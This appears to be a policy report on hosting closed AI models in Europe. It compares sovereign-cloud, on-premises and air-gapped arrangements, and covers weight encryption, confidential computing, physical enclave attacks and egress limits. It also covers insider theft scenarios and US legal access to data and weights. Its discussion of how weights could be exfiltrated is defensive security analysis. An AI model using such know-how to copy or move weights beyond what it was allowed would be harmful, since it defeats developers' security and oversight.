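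Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, the German state around Berlin, in January 2026. According to *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, by Fröhlich and Söldner, Amazon runs it through separate companies under German law and plans to invest €7.8 billion by 2040. Kathrin Renz heads the German operating company, and Stéphane Israël, former head of the rocket company Arianespace, manages the cloud as a whole.

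The managers and staff are in Europe, but the owner, Amazon, is American. The cloud also has an advisory board, which can raise objections but doesn't hold any keys or passwords. Amazon announced five new board members at the launch. Three were its own employees, and the two independent members were Philippe Lavigne, a retired French general, and Sinéad McSweeney, a former Twitter executive.

AWS has stricter rules for administrators of its European Sovereign Cloud than for those at its other European data centres. Mustafa Isik, its chief technologist for sovereign cloud, said that only EU residents operate the cloud, and only while they are physically in the EU, according to Constellation Research's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud available with EU AWS Local Zones on deck*. An American living in Berlin could qualify, because the rule is based on residence rather than citizenship. However,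 최 (2026) reports in *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공* that AWS is gradually moving towards a workforce of EU citizens.

The cloud is physically and logically separate from AWS's other regions. AWS keeps customers' files in the EU unless they choose otherwise, along with the records of their users, permissions and settings. These records matter because someone who controlled the permissions could give themselves access to the files. Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU* reports that AWS also says the cloud can keep running if connections fail.

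The operator still depends on Amazon. Israël and Renz work for the Amazon group and run its software, and their engineers would ordinarily install the updates it produces. In Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), a presentation sponsored by AWS, Isik divides sovereignty into data sovereignty, which covers where data are and who can access them, and operational sovereignty, which covers resilience, independence and transparency. A subsidiary of an American company can meet much of this definition. A customer who worries about instructions from Amazon's headquarters in Seattle needs to know whether European managers could refuse them, which depends partly on the law.

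AWS controls entry to the data halls, administers the machines and decides who may have an account. Google has roughly the same control at Waltham Cross, except that AWS's staff must be in the EU.

### Which models AWS offers in Brandenburg

Claude is not among the models that AWS has announced for the sovereign cloud. The announcements instead consist mostly of open-weight models:

| Model | Weights | Public status in Brandenburg |
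|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, from Google (three sizes) | Open | Available since September 2026 |
| Models from OpenAI and Mistral AI | Open | Announced in May 2026 |
| Nova 2 Lite, from Amazon | Closed | Announced in May 2026 |
| Claude, from Anthropic | Closed | None announced |

Some of the models announced in May seem to have arrived late. Fröhlich and Söldner wrote that Amazon planned to add them in the following months, but in late September 최 described Gemma 4 as the cloud's first open-weight family. If that is right, the OpenAI and Mistral models were still unavailable four months after the announcement.

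Amazon developed Nova 2 Lite, the only closed model that AWS has announced for Brandenburg, so hosting it there doesn't require any developer to trust another company with its weights.

Amazon also promoted Kiro, a programming tool that uses Claude, at the Hamburg event where it announced the new models, but this does not mean that Claude runs in Brandenburg. *EU-Region für Claude* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that customers can get Claude in an EU region through AWS, although Anthropic's own platform offers only American or global processing. That region is part of the ordinary AWS cloud, which lacks the sovereign cloud's separate companies and staffing rules.

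Claude's absence may have more to do with a shortage of suitable chips than with Anthropic's fear of theft. Fear of theft is probably not the main reason, because Anthropic already lets AWS run Claude elsewhere in Europe, and the same group would control the machines in Brandenburg. In May, the new AI servers in Brandenburg used Nvidia's L4, a small chip with 24 gigabytes of memory. At 8 bits per weight, the trillion-weight model would need 42 of these chips, whereas the largest Gemma 4 model that AWS offers, with 31 billion weights, would need two. This evidence is inconclusive because AWS may have larger chips there for its own model service.

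For the models it does offer, AWS processes requests only in Brandenburg, without the option of global processing that its ordinary cloud has. It also promises "zero operator access", meaning that its staff cannot see prompts or answers. This promise covers customers' data but not a model's weights. By default, AWS doesn't store prompts or answers or share them with the model's developer, although it may keep some data for certain models to detect misuse.

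The Brandenburg site is rated "no evidence" for hosting a closed frontier model. If AWS added Claude there and guaranteed local processing, the rating would rise to "probable", or to "confirmed" if AWS also named the building.

### Claude in a customer's own data centre

Through its AI Factories service, AWS installs its equipment in a building the customer provides. Amazon launched the service in December 2025 and added Claude a year later, which let customers run Claude on their own premises for the first time, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way.

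Suppose that a bank in Vienna bought the service. The work would be divided roughly as follows:

1. The bank provides the floor space, electricity and cooling.
2. AWS installs the chips, storage and network, and connects the site to its services.
3. AWS loads the model and keeps the system running.
4. The bank's staff send prompts, and the machines answer them inside the building.

The bank would house the machines and be the end customer, while AWS would operate them. The bank's guards could refuse entry to an AWS technician, but its IT department would not administer the machines. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Claude on-premises* that the customer and AWS agree on the nationality and security clearance of the staff who run them. A government customer could insist that these staff be its own citizens, but they would still work for AWS.

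Customers therefore control the building but only partly control the computers, although *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) says they run Claude "in environments they control". The bank could stop the service by cutting the power, and AWS could stop it remotely while the site stayed connected. Anthropic could probably require AWS to withdraw a model, and the two companies decide which new models become available and when. Customers can get the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, but the more capable Fable models are available only in some countries.

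The weights would be in the bank's building. Amazon says that AWS met Anthropic's security requirements. *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Amazon gives a new generation of its security hardware, Nitro v7, as one reason Anthropic allowed the arrangement. Amazon says that nobody at AWS can reach customers' prompts on these machines. Anthropic also needs protection from the bank's employees, who could be alone with the hardware every night, so the hardware would have to protect the weights even if they opened the cabinet.

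Cornelißen found no independent test of the protection and no public price. AWS and Anthropic don't describe a version that runs without an outside connection. The product was one day old when the article appeared, so these gaps aren't surprising, but a cautious buyer would want independent test results before signing.

Press coverage makes the service sound more established than it is. Wheatley wrote that the Turkish bank Akbank "is using" it for customer support and risk management, but Amazon described Akbank only as one of several organisations "looking to" bring Claude on site. Amazon is the better source, since it would have reason to advertise a working customer. The other two organisations Amazon named, Petrobras and the legal software company Forlex, are Brazilian. Amazon has not named a customer in the EU or Britain.

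### Google's disconnected system

Google Distributed Cloud can run "air-gapped", with no connection to the internet or to Google. Google sells it to armed forces, intelligence agencies and other public bodies that handle classified information. In September 2025 Britain's Ministry of Defence agreed a contract worth about £400 million for the system.

The system can run Gemini, which Google made generally available on its air-gapped systems in August 2025, shortly before the British contract. However, there is no public confirmation that the ministry uses Gemini or has enough AI chips to do so. The system can also run the ordinary databases, maps and intelligence-analysis software that armed forces need. The British contract therefore rates as "no evidence" for a frontier model.

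The machines would presumably be in a building that the ministry or a cleared contractor controls, so the ministry would decide who enters. Google allows the customer, a partner company or Google itself to administer such a system. Even if Google's employees did the work, they would need the ministry's permission to enter and would have to follow its rules.

An air-gapped machine in a British bunker could not fetch a key from Google's servers, so Google would have to deliver everything needed to start Gemini. Someone would also have to carry in each update and new version on a disk or another approved device. Google would not automatically receive records of who had logged in or how often the model had run.

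Google would also lose most of its power to stop use. It could still refuse to supply new versions, repairs or spare parts. It could also build in a licence that expires, but a defence ministry would be reluctant to accept a system that might stop working during a war. The ministry could cut off any user at once.

Several things would still discourage the ministry from extracting the weights. Google can keep them encrypted on disk and use confidential computing to shield them while the model runs. The contract presumably forbids copying, and a ministry that broke it would risk losing Google's support for a system that cost hundreds of millions of pounds. The ministry would also gain little in normal times, since it can already use the model as much as its chips allow. It would be most tempted if Google or the American government threatened to end the arrangement, because a private copy would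 let it keep using the model.

A criminal might find it harder to steal Gemini from a defence ministry than from a commercial data centre, because the ministry has vetted staff, heavily guarded sites and long experience of keeping secrets. A disconnected system also gives remote attackers no network connection to use. But Google has to accept that it might never find out if the ministry itself took a copy.

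### Why local control worries developers

The more a European customer can do without the developer's permission, the more the developer has to trust it with the weights. The arrangements compare as follows, assuming that each runs a closed model:

| Arrangement | Who controls entry | Who administers | Who can stop use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delos Cloud | Delos or its landlord | Delos | Delos; OpenAI too if it keeps the key |
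| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS | AWS staff in the EU | AWS |
| AWS AI Factory | Customer | AWS | Customer, by cutting the power; AWS; probably the developer, through AWS |
| Google's air-gapped system | Customer | Customer, partner or Google | Customer; Google only gradually, unless the licence expires |

One of the two main reasons customers want more control is confidentiality. Dominik Asam, SAP's finance chief, said clients regularly ask whether a model could send their data somewhere unsuitable, according to EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow*. Running a model in the customer's own building helps keep data confidential even if an American company administers the model, provided the hardware works as promised.

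The other reason is continuity, which is harder to secure. In June 2026, days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic halted access to it and Mythos 5, two of its most capable models. European customers had no say in the decision. Anthropic said it understood that the American government had learned of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Euronews' *Anthropic stoppt Zugang zu Top-KI* (2026).

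After US restrictions on AI access, Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Running the same models in Europe would not have helped much by itself, because Anthropic could still have halted them if it kept control of the keys and accounts. To rule that out, the European host would have needed its own working copy of the models and the right to keep using it, and Anthropic would have needed to trust the host with both.

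Developers have good reasons to refuse. A developer cannot recall stolen weights, while a customer that loses access can often switch to another model. Each new host adds employees and suppliers who might steal the weights or expose them by mistake. A careful bank might persuade Anthropic that the bank's staff are trustworthy, but Anthropic would have to repeat the assessment for every bank that wanted the same terms.

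Developers also have a safety reason to keep control. If someone finds an easy way to get a model to help with cyberattacks, the developer may need to fix or withdraw the model within hours, which it can't do on a machine it can't reach. Monitoring for misuse is also difficult if the host promises that nobody can see the prompts. This argument is strongest for the most capable models, which may be why Anthropic limits Fable to fewer countries than its other models. It is weaker for small models that can do no more than existing open-weight ones.

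Customers can reply that the same power lets a developer, or a government putting pressure on it, cut off a hospital that has done nothing wrong. They can also choose an open-weight model, which may be less capable, but its developer can't withdraw a copy that is already running. Cornelißen recommends such models to anyone who needs to keep operating if a provider refuses or isn't allowed to continue. Anthropic and OpenAI lose business when big banks and public bodies choose these models, so they have a commercial reason to compromise.

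One possible compromise is a licence that outlasts a dispute. A machine in Vienna could contact the developer every night and receive permission to run the model for the next 30 days. If the developer stopped renewing the licence, the bank would have about a month to switch to another model. With a one-day licence, it would have until the next evening. A one-year licence would give the bank almost everything it wanted, but the developer might be unable to stop a seriously flawed model from running for another year.

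The length of the licence would determine how long the bank could keep using the model without the developer's consent. The licence would not protect against theft, because someone who had copied the weights could remove the licence check and run them on another machine.

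## Whether encryption keeps the host away from the weights

To prevent theft, developers need to stop the host from copying the weights. Encryption does this well while the model is stored on a disk, but much less well once the machine is running, because the administrator of an ordinary server can read its memory. Confidential computing on recent Nvidia chips provides most of the missing protection, but the chip makers don't promise that it will withstand someone who can open the server.

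### On disk, on the network and in memory

Only someone with the key can read a model that is encrypted on disk. RAND recommends 256-bit encryption for stored weights from the second of its five security levels upwards. Nobody can guess a key that long, so a thief who takes a disk gets nothing useful without the key. The thief could keep the file in case the key leaks years later, but the model would probably be out of date by then.

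It therefore matters a great deal where the key is. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the service that stores it:

- The host's own key service is the most convenient. But the host runs it and could technically use the key, and an intruder who took over the developer's account there could change the rules and decrypt the model.
- A server that belongs to the developer puts the rules out of the host's reach. The developer then has to build and defend that server, and the key has to cross an outside network.
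- A key service inside the protected machine itself means that the key never leaves. This is the hardest to build, and RAND's top two levels effectively require it.

The term "customer-managed keys" can hide this difference because cloud companies often use it when the customer sets the rules for a key but the host's service stores it.

Ordinary network encryption stops anyone who taps a cable between the storage and the server from reading the weights, but it doesn't stop the administrators of the machines at either end, where the data are readable.

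An administrator doesn't need to break the disk encryption to get the weights, because the weights are readable in memory while the model is running. The administrator can wait for the server to fetch the key and load the model, and then copy the weights from memory.

### How confidential computing works on Nvidia's chips

Confidential computing is meant to let an operator run a model without being able to read it. The model stays inside a protected area called an enclave. The server's main processor needs an enclave as well as the AI chips, because the program that loads the model runs on the main processor and handles readable weights, as Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains. In the design that Nvidia sets out in NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, a model starts roughly like this:

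1. The developer encrypts the weights and decides which hardware and software may receive the key.
2. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The main processor encrypts its memory with keys that the operator's own software never has.
3. The main processor and the AI chips each produce an attestation, a signed report of what they are and what they are running.
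4. A key service checks the reports against the developer's rules. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can open.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips over an encrypted connection.

The signature in the third step is hard to fake because Nvidia builds a secret into every chip. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the chip combines this secret with a fingerprint of its firmware (built-in software) to create the key that signs its reports. A chain of five certificates links the chip to Nvidia. The key service can therefore tell a genuine chip with the right firmware from an imitation.

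Suppose an engineer at Noordrek, the operator in the Antwerp example, adds a line to the loading program that saves a second copy of the weights. This changes the program's fingerprint, so Larkspur's key service doesn't send the key. The engineer can still run the approved program, but can't see inside it while it runs.

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting each party inspect the source code and rebuild the program to check that it matches the one running. The developer also has to remove old versions from the approved list. Otherwise a thief could run an old version with a known flaw, and the key service would still give it the key.

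Slower performance is no longer a good reason to leave confidential computing off. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with and without it on a server with eight B200 chips. Inference slowed by only 1–3% with good settings, but by 30–40% with poor ones. Training on all eight chips slowed by 10–13%. Data reached each chip at about 10 gigabytes per second, so the trillion-weight model from the earlier example, split across eight chips, would load in about 13 seconds. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. They assumed the protection was secure and measured only its effect on speed.

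Older chips offer less protection. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor its direct links to other chips, and that the next generation encrypts both. The H200s in CoreWeave's English halls are from the same generation as the H100. The trillion-weight model would need all eight chips in an H200 server, so a developer who wanted full protection there would have to send traffic between the chips through the main processor, which is slower. Munich has the newer B200s. CoreWeave's Scottish halls will also have newer chips, but the GB300 design pairs them with Nvidia's own main processor, while Asad and Grunseid tested one from Intel.

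### Who the developer still has to trust

Nvidia is fairly open about the limits. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that the design should stop the host's administrators from reading the weights, the keys or the protected memory. But it leaves the developer relying on several other people:

- Nvidia and the maker of the main processor, usually Intel or AMD, have to keep their signing keys secret and their firmware free of serious flaws.
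- Whoever writes the software inside the virtual machine has to make sure that it doesn't leak the weights.
- Whoever runs the key service has to apply the rules honestly and keep intruders out.
- Whoever has physical possession of the servers has to leave the hardware alone.

The operator can still stop the service. Nvidia also excludes side channels, which are clues such as timing or power use that can reveal what a chip is doing.

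Physical possession is the hardest of these to deal with. In October 2025 researchers published *TEE.fail*, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's main processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest protections, even on fully updated machines. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations. Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared weeks earlier but worked only with an older type of memory.

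Nvidia's protection relies on the enclave in the main processor, so the researchers could use a signing key stolen from that processor to undermine the check on the AI chip without breaking the chip itself. An attacker could then run AI software that appeared to be protected but wasn't. If a developer's key service accepted the false report, it would send the decryption key to a machine whose owner could read everything.

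According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to stop attacks requiring physical access. They had said the same about the two earlier attacks, and Nvidia also lists physical attack among its exclusions. These statements describe the products fairly, but they don't help a developer whose weights are in another company's building.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues noted in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (March 2026) that commercial protections still excluded physical attacks. They want AI chips that resist tampering and control access to their own memory without relying on the main processor, but warn that such features take years to develop. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda, proposes dedicated hardware to hold weights where enclaves are not secure enough.

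Such an attack requires skill, equipment and time alone with an open server, so locked cabinets and cameras help protect the weights even when the encryption works perfectly. They protect the developer well against a dishonest technician but poorly against the host, which controls the locks and the recordings. The risk is greater when the customer houses the machines, as with AWS's AI Factories.

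### Who holds the keys at each site

At Crawley and in Docklands, the tenant can probably control its own keys. CoreWeave says that it encrypts data in storage and in transit, and that it supports customer-managed keys "where available", but it doesn't specify which sites or services that covers. Its planned service for keeping keys outside CoreWeave would give tenants firmer control over stored weights, but would not by itself protect weights in memory.

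CoreWeave also says in an undated statement that it is developing a system to check its main processors, AI chips and network processors through attestation. In a description of its security architecture last updated in July 2026, CoreWeave covers encryption on disk and on the network but doesn't mention confidential computing.

Nvidia's design would also be awkward to use on CoreWeave's bare-metal servers, because it relies on a virtual machine and the servers have no hypervisor to run one. However, CoreWeave mentions Kata Containers, software that wraps each program in a small virtual machine, so Nvidia's design may be compatible with its setup. Without a specific promise in its contract, a tenant should assume that CoreWeave's administrators could read weights in memory.

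At Waltham Cross, Google runs the machines and holds Gemini's encryption keys, so encryption can't keep the host away from the weights. It can still protect the weights from intruders, disk thieves and employees without permission to use the keys.

Google's TPUs may lack the protection that Nvidia's chips have. elsiejang1 wrote in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. This is a personal newsletter, so it is weak evidence, and Google may have added the feature since. Google Cloud does offer confidential computing on Nvidia's H100s. The difference matters most to Anthropic, which also runs Claude on TPUs and would depend more heavily there on Google's rules for its own staff.

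The American models on T-Systems' own machines in Munich are open-weight, so they don't need encryption to keep their weights secret. The B200 chips support confidential computing, but a customer with a secret model, such as Agile Robots, would need to find out whether T-Systems turns it on and whether the key service belongs to the customer or to T-Systems.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report sorts defences by the attackers they should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it:

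| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights; a log of who uses them |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Guarded data centres; keys in a key management system |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Frequent searches for intruders and unauthorised devices |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing that resists physical attack; hardware limits on outgoing data |
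| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision for everyone who enters |

Level 4 would be difficult to reach in any rented hall. RAND says a cloud service is not secure enough for it unless the developer's hardware is in at least a separate room. CoreWeave's single-tenant zones reserve the machines and the network, but its definition of these zones doesn't mention a separate room. RAND also requires confidential computing with protection against physical attacks, which Nvidia's current products don't offer. RAND's requirements are benchmarks rather than a formal standard, so a host might make up for one missing measure with others.

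RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. Its experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Thiergart and colleagues have since turned level 5 into a draft standard, which they hope developers can meet by 2028 or 2029. They would keep the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection, so those models couldn't be offered to European customers as an ordinary service. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to research know-how but doesn't replace the levels for weights.

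In May 2025, when Anthropic introduced a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3, it said that it used more than 100 security controls. Two people have to authorise access to the weights, certain computers can run only approved programs, and the company had begun to limit outgoing data. According to Anthropic's report on these safeguards, they are meant to protect the weights from attackers who don't work for a state, which is closest to RAND's level 3.

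Jason Clinton says Anthropic's protections cover cloud environments like any others. If so, they should also apply on rented machines, though some would need the cooperation of the host, which runs the building and much of the network. Google's published commitments, built around its "Security Level 2+", concern how well it guards its own models. Clinton and OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, both contributed to the draft standard for level 5, though neither necessarily endorses all of it.

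### Limits on outgoing data

Limits on outgoing data can help protect the weights even after the encryption has failed. A model is much larger than the answers it gives, so a slow connection can carry the answers but takes a long time to carry the model.

The trillion-weight model's 1,000 gigabytes are 8,000 gigabits. CoreWeave gives each of its regions at least 200 gigabits per second of internet capacity, so at full speed the file could leave in 40 seconds. Slower connections give the defenders more time:

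| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1,000 gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 200 gigabits per second | 40 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |

RAND suggests a far stricter limit at level 4. In its example, the data leaving a protected system in a year would total no more than 5% of the size of the weights. For this model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes per second, so a thief would need 20 years to take the whole file.

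A busy service could not work within that limit. If each conversation produces 20 tokens per second, at about 4 bytes per token, one H200 server with 64 open conversations would send about 5,100 bytes per second, more than three times the limit. Compression would help, but images would make the problem worse. A data centre could give each server its own limit, but then a thief who controlled 20 servers could take a different twentieth of the model from each and have the whole model within a year.

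A looser limit would still help. If the whole Crawley campus served the 150,000 conversations estimated earlier, its answers would need about 96 megabits per second, so a limit of 100 megabits per second would let them through. A thief who used the entire connection would need 22 hours, and customers would notice that their answers had stopped. A thief who used a tenth of it would need about nine days. Either way, the developer would have time to spot the transfer and stop it, which 40 seconds would hardly allow.

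RAND's experts disagreed about this measure more than about most others. Some thought it would be extremely useful and cause little disruption, while others thought it would fail and harm legitimate work.

CoreWeave manages the network processors in the servers it rents out, so a limit set on them would restrain a thief or a careless tenant, but CoreWeave could lift it. RAND prefers a physical limit, such as a cable that can't carry more data, although someone in the building could replace the cable. The limit also has to cover CoreWeave's private lines between regions. It wouldn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so developers still need to encrypt the stored file.

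### Three people who might try to copy the model

Suppose three people each want to copy Larkspur's model from the Antwerp site: an engineer at the landlord, Scheldehal, an administrator at the operator, Noordrek, and a Larkspur employee.

The Scheldehal engineer has a good reason to be in the building but no login. A stolen disk would contain only the encrypted file. To read the weights, the engineer would have to get into Noordrek's cabinet, open a server and attach special equipment to it without being caught. Confidential computing isn't designed to stop that, so Larkspur depends on the locks, the cameras and whoever watches them.

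The Noordrek administrator is the most dangerous of the three if the site doesn't use confidential computing. They could read the weights from memory remotely and, with no limit on outgoing data, send them away in under a minute. With confidential computing, they could start and stop the model but not read it, and Larkspur's key service would not release the key to any program they had altered. To read the weights, they would need an unknown flaw in the protection or an accomplice at the server. But if Larkspur had used Noordrek's key service, the administrator might be able to change its rules and decrypt the stored file.

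The Larkspur employee may not need the Antwerp site. They could copy the weights in California before anyone encrypts them, or add a weight-leaking program to the approved list. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting model weights, developers still sometimes keep weights on researchers' own computers, although this is becoming less common.

The best defences against this employee are requiring a second person to approve access and limiting how many people have it. Some of RAND's experts said that weights can't be secure unless access is limited to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Larkspur would face the same risk if it moved the model from Antwerp to its own building.

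## Which governments can order access, and from whom

A government can order the company that controls the locks and encryption to give it access, so it doesn't have to break through them as a thief would. American, British, German and EU authorities all have some power over the sites compared here. The effect of an order depends on which company receives it and what that company can access.

### Three kinds of order

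| Order | Who can usually comply | Who usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over customer data | The company that sells the model; the operator, if it can read its machines | The landlord |
| Hand over or copy the weights | The developer; the operator, if it can read its machines | The landlord; a reseller |
| Stop or continue a service | The developer and the operator; the landlord can stop it but can't keep it going alone | The chip supplier, at least at short notice |

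Lawmakers wrote most access laws for police and intelligence agencies that wanted emails, phone records and stored files, so far more law covers orders for customer data than any other kind of order. Stop orders come mainly from other areas of law, such as sanctions, export controls and product safety.

Courts can often order an AI company to act without involving the data centre. In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. OpenAI had to comply regardless of whose data centres held the logs.

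### The CLOUD Act and the test of control

American police usually get data from cloud companies under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Microsoft refused to hand over emails it stored in Ireland, and an appeals court sided with it in 2016. Congress settled the dispute in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act. The new provision in the U.S. Code, *§ 2713. Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires a provider to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are in the United States or abroad.

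Control is the broadest of the three terms. Lawyers at the University of Cologne, who studied the question for Germany's interior ministry in March 2025, found that American courts disagree about its meaning. Some ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data, and others whether it could obtain them in practice. In a 1959 case about a bank's foreign records, an appeals court found that the bank controlled a branch's records if an officer could have them sent to head office for any business purpose.

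By that standard, Tidewell, the Virginian group in the Antwerp example, probably controls the files of its Dutch subsidiary, Noordrek, because its officers can tell Noordrek's managers to send files to Virginia. If Dutch law allowed those managers to refuse, Tidewell would have a better defence in a court that asks whether it has a legal right to the files than in one that asks whether it can obtain them in practice.

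The Act applies only to companies that American courts already have power over. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) explains that this power is easiest to show for companies located in the United States, while for foreign companies it depends on their dealings there. Modest dealings can be enough. The Cologne lawyers cite an appeals court that allowed a lawsuit against Scrutinizer, a German software company with no American office, because it had served 156 American customers through its website. However, such dealings give a court power only over disputes connected with them.

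Police normally need a warrant to get the content of messages. According to the Department of Justice, a judge must find probable cause that a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. The warrant must also describe the data, and bulk collection is not allowed.

A company can't refuse an American order just because disclosure would break another country's law. In 1968 an American court made a bank produce German records even though this exposed the bank to civil claims in Germany. The CLOUD Act created a formal right to object, but only when disclosure would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States. Britain has such an agreement, but the EU doesn't. The right also doesn't cover American customers' data, so CoreWeave couldn't use it to protect an American developer's weights at Crawley.

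### Whether the law covers weights

The Stored Communications Act covers the contents of communications and information about customers. Whether model weights qualify depends on who owns them and who stores them.

If OpenAI rented the Crawley hall and kept a model there, CoreWeave would hold the weights as a customer's file, sent over a network for storage and processing. The Act covers such files if the host is a "remote computing service", meaning it sells storage or processing to the public. CoreWeave does, so it could probably be ordered to hand over the weights, though no public ruling appears to have settled whether it could.

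Google's Gemini weights at Waltham Cross are its own data, not data it stores for a customer. The University of Cologne lawyers concluded that the Act doesn't cover a provider's other business data, and noted that a company can be a covered provider for one piece of information and not for another. Gemini's weights therefore seem to fall outside the Act, but an American court could still order Google to produce its own files in an ordinary criminal or civil case.

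An American authority that wanted a Californian developer's weights would probably seek them in California rather than Sussex, because the developer has the original there and an ordinary search warrant could cover it. Hosting the model in Europe allows European governments to demand a copy too, while the American government still can.

### Foreign intelligence under section 702

American intelligence agencies have used a different law since 2008, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It works roughly like this:

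1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence describe the kinds of foreign intelligence they want and the procedures for collecting it.
2. A court that meets in secret reviews the plan and can approve it for up to a year.
3. The agencies choose their targets, who must be non-Americans believed to be abroad. They don't need a court order for each one.
4. The government sends directives to providers, which must help or challenge the directive in the same court.

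The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Section 702 is no longer in force, but collection under it continues. The House of Representatives failed to extend the law on 11 June 2026, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), and it lapsed the next day. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives remain enforceable until they expire. The court reportedly approved a year of collection in March, so collection can continue until March 2027. After that, the agencies would generally need a court order for each target.

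Congress may revive the law before then. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes an effort to add it to the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority can reform it. Civil liberties groups want to require agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages, but that requirement wouldn't protect European customers.

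Under section 702, American intelligence agencies could target a European who sends prompts to an American company if they had a foreign-intelligence reason. American developers' weights are much safer because the agencies may not intentionally target American persons, which legally include companies incorporated in the United States. This rule does not protect a German firm's private model.

The law may also apply to landlords. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that an unnamed company's service was outside the definition of a provider (ODNI's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order and Related 2023 Opinion*). The dispute reportedly concerned a data centre (NCJA's *Privacy Advocates Dispute Data Center Provision in Wiretap Bill*). Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the definition to include any service provider with "access to equipment" that may transmit or store communications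 (U.S. Code, *§ 1881. Definitions*). It exempted homes, restaurants and some other places, but not data centres or commercial landlords.

The law firm ZwillGen objected that a company could be covered just for having access to equipment, even if it provides no communications service. It had warned that an earlier draft appeared to cover colocation providers and business landlords. The Senate Intelligence Committee replied that Congress meant only the type of company in the court case, and that the number of such companies was "extremely small" (Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024)). A landlord could cite that statement in court, but the law itself doesn't include the limit.

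Section 702's reach over servers in Europe is also unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes it as collection from domestic communications systems. The Cologne lawyers think it can extend to a foreign server that an American company controls. Stephen Vladeck, an American law professor, advised German data-protection authorities that data held only by non-Americans abroad may fall outside section 702, according to JD Supra's *The German DSK Expert Opinion on FISA*.

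Executive Order 12333, a presidential order from 1981, authorises US intelligence agencies to collect data abroad without a provider's help. It imposes no duties on companies. The National Security Agency has confirmed that this collection includes exploiting weaknesses in telecommunications networks. Neither a contract nor the choice of legal owner protects against that, so the host has to rely on its technical security.

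### How these laws apply to the operators

CoreWeave is an American company that administers its own servers, so an American court can order it to produce customer data from its servers in Crawley. But a server that only runs a model may hold very little data, and the company renting it is more likely to keep conversations and account records. Under 2017 Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should approach the business customer before its cloud provider where possible.

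At Waltham Cross, an authority needs to deal only with Google. Google can challenge an order, but no separate host or developer would necessarily find out about it.

T-Systems' own machines in Munich are the hardest for an American court to reach, because they have no American operator or parent company. T-Systems' parent, Deutsche Telekom, owns most of T-Mobile US, but the University of Cologne lawyers note that owning an American subsidiary isn't enough to give American courts general power over a foreign parent. In a case against Daimler, the US Supreme Court refused to let a Californian court hear claims about the company's conduct in Argentina. T-Mobile US also can't order its parent to send it files. An American court could still have power over T-Systems in a case connected with T-Systems' own American business.

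An American court could order Nvidia to hand over data it already had, but Nvidia has no known standing login to the systems in Munich. Ordering it to create one through a software update would be a much bigger step. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way in and dropped the case, so higher courts never decided whether such an order was lawful.

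None of this protects a T-Systems customer who chooses Claude, because T-Systems forwards those requests to Google. An American court can approach Google directly.

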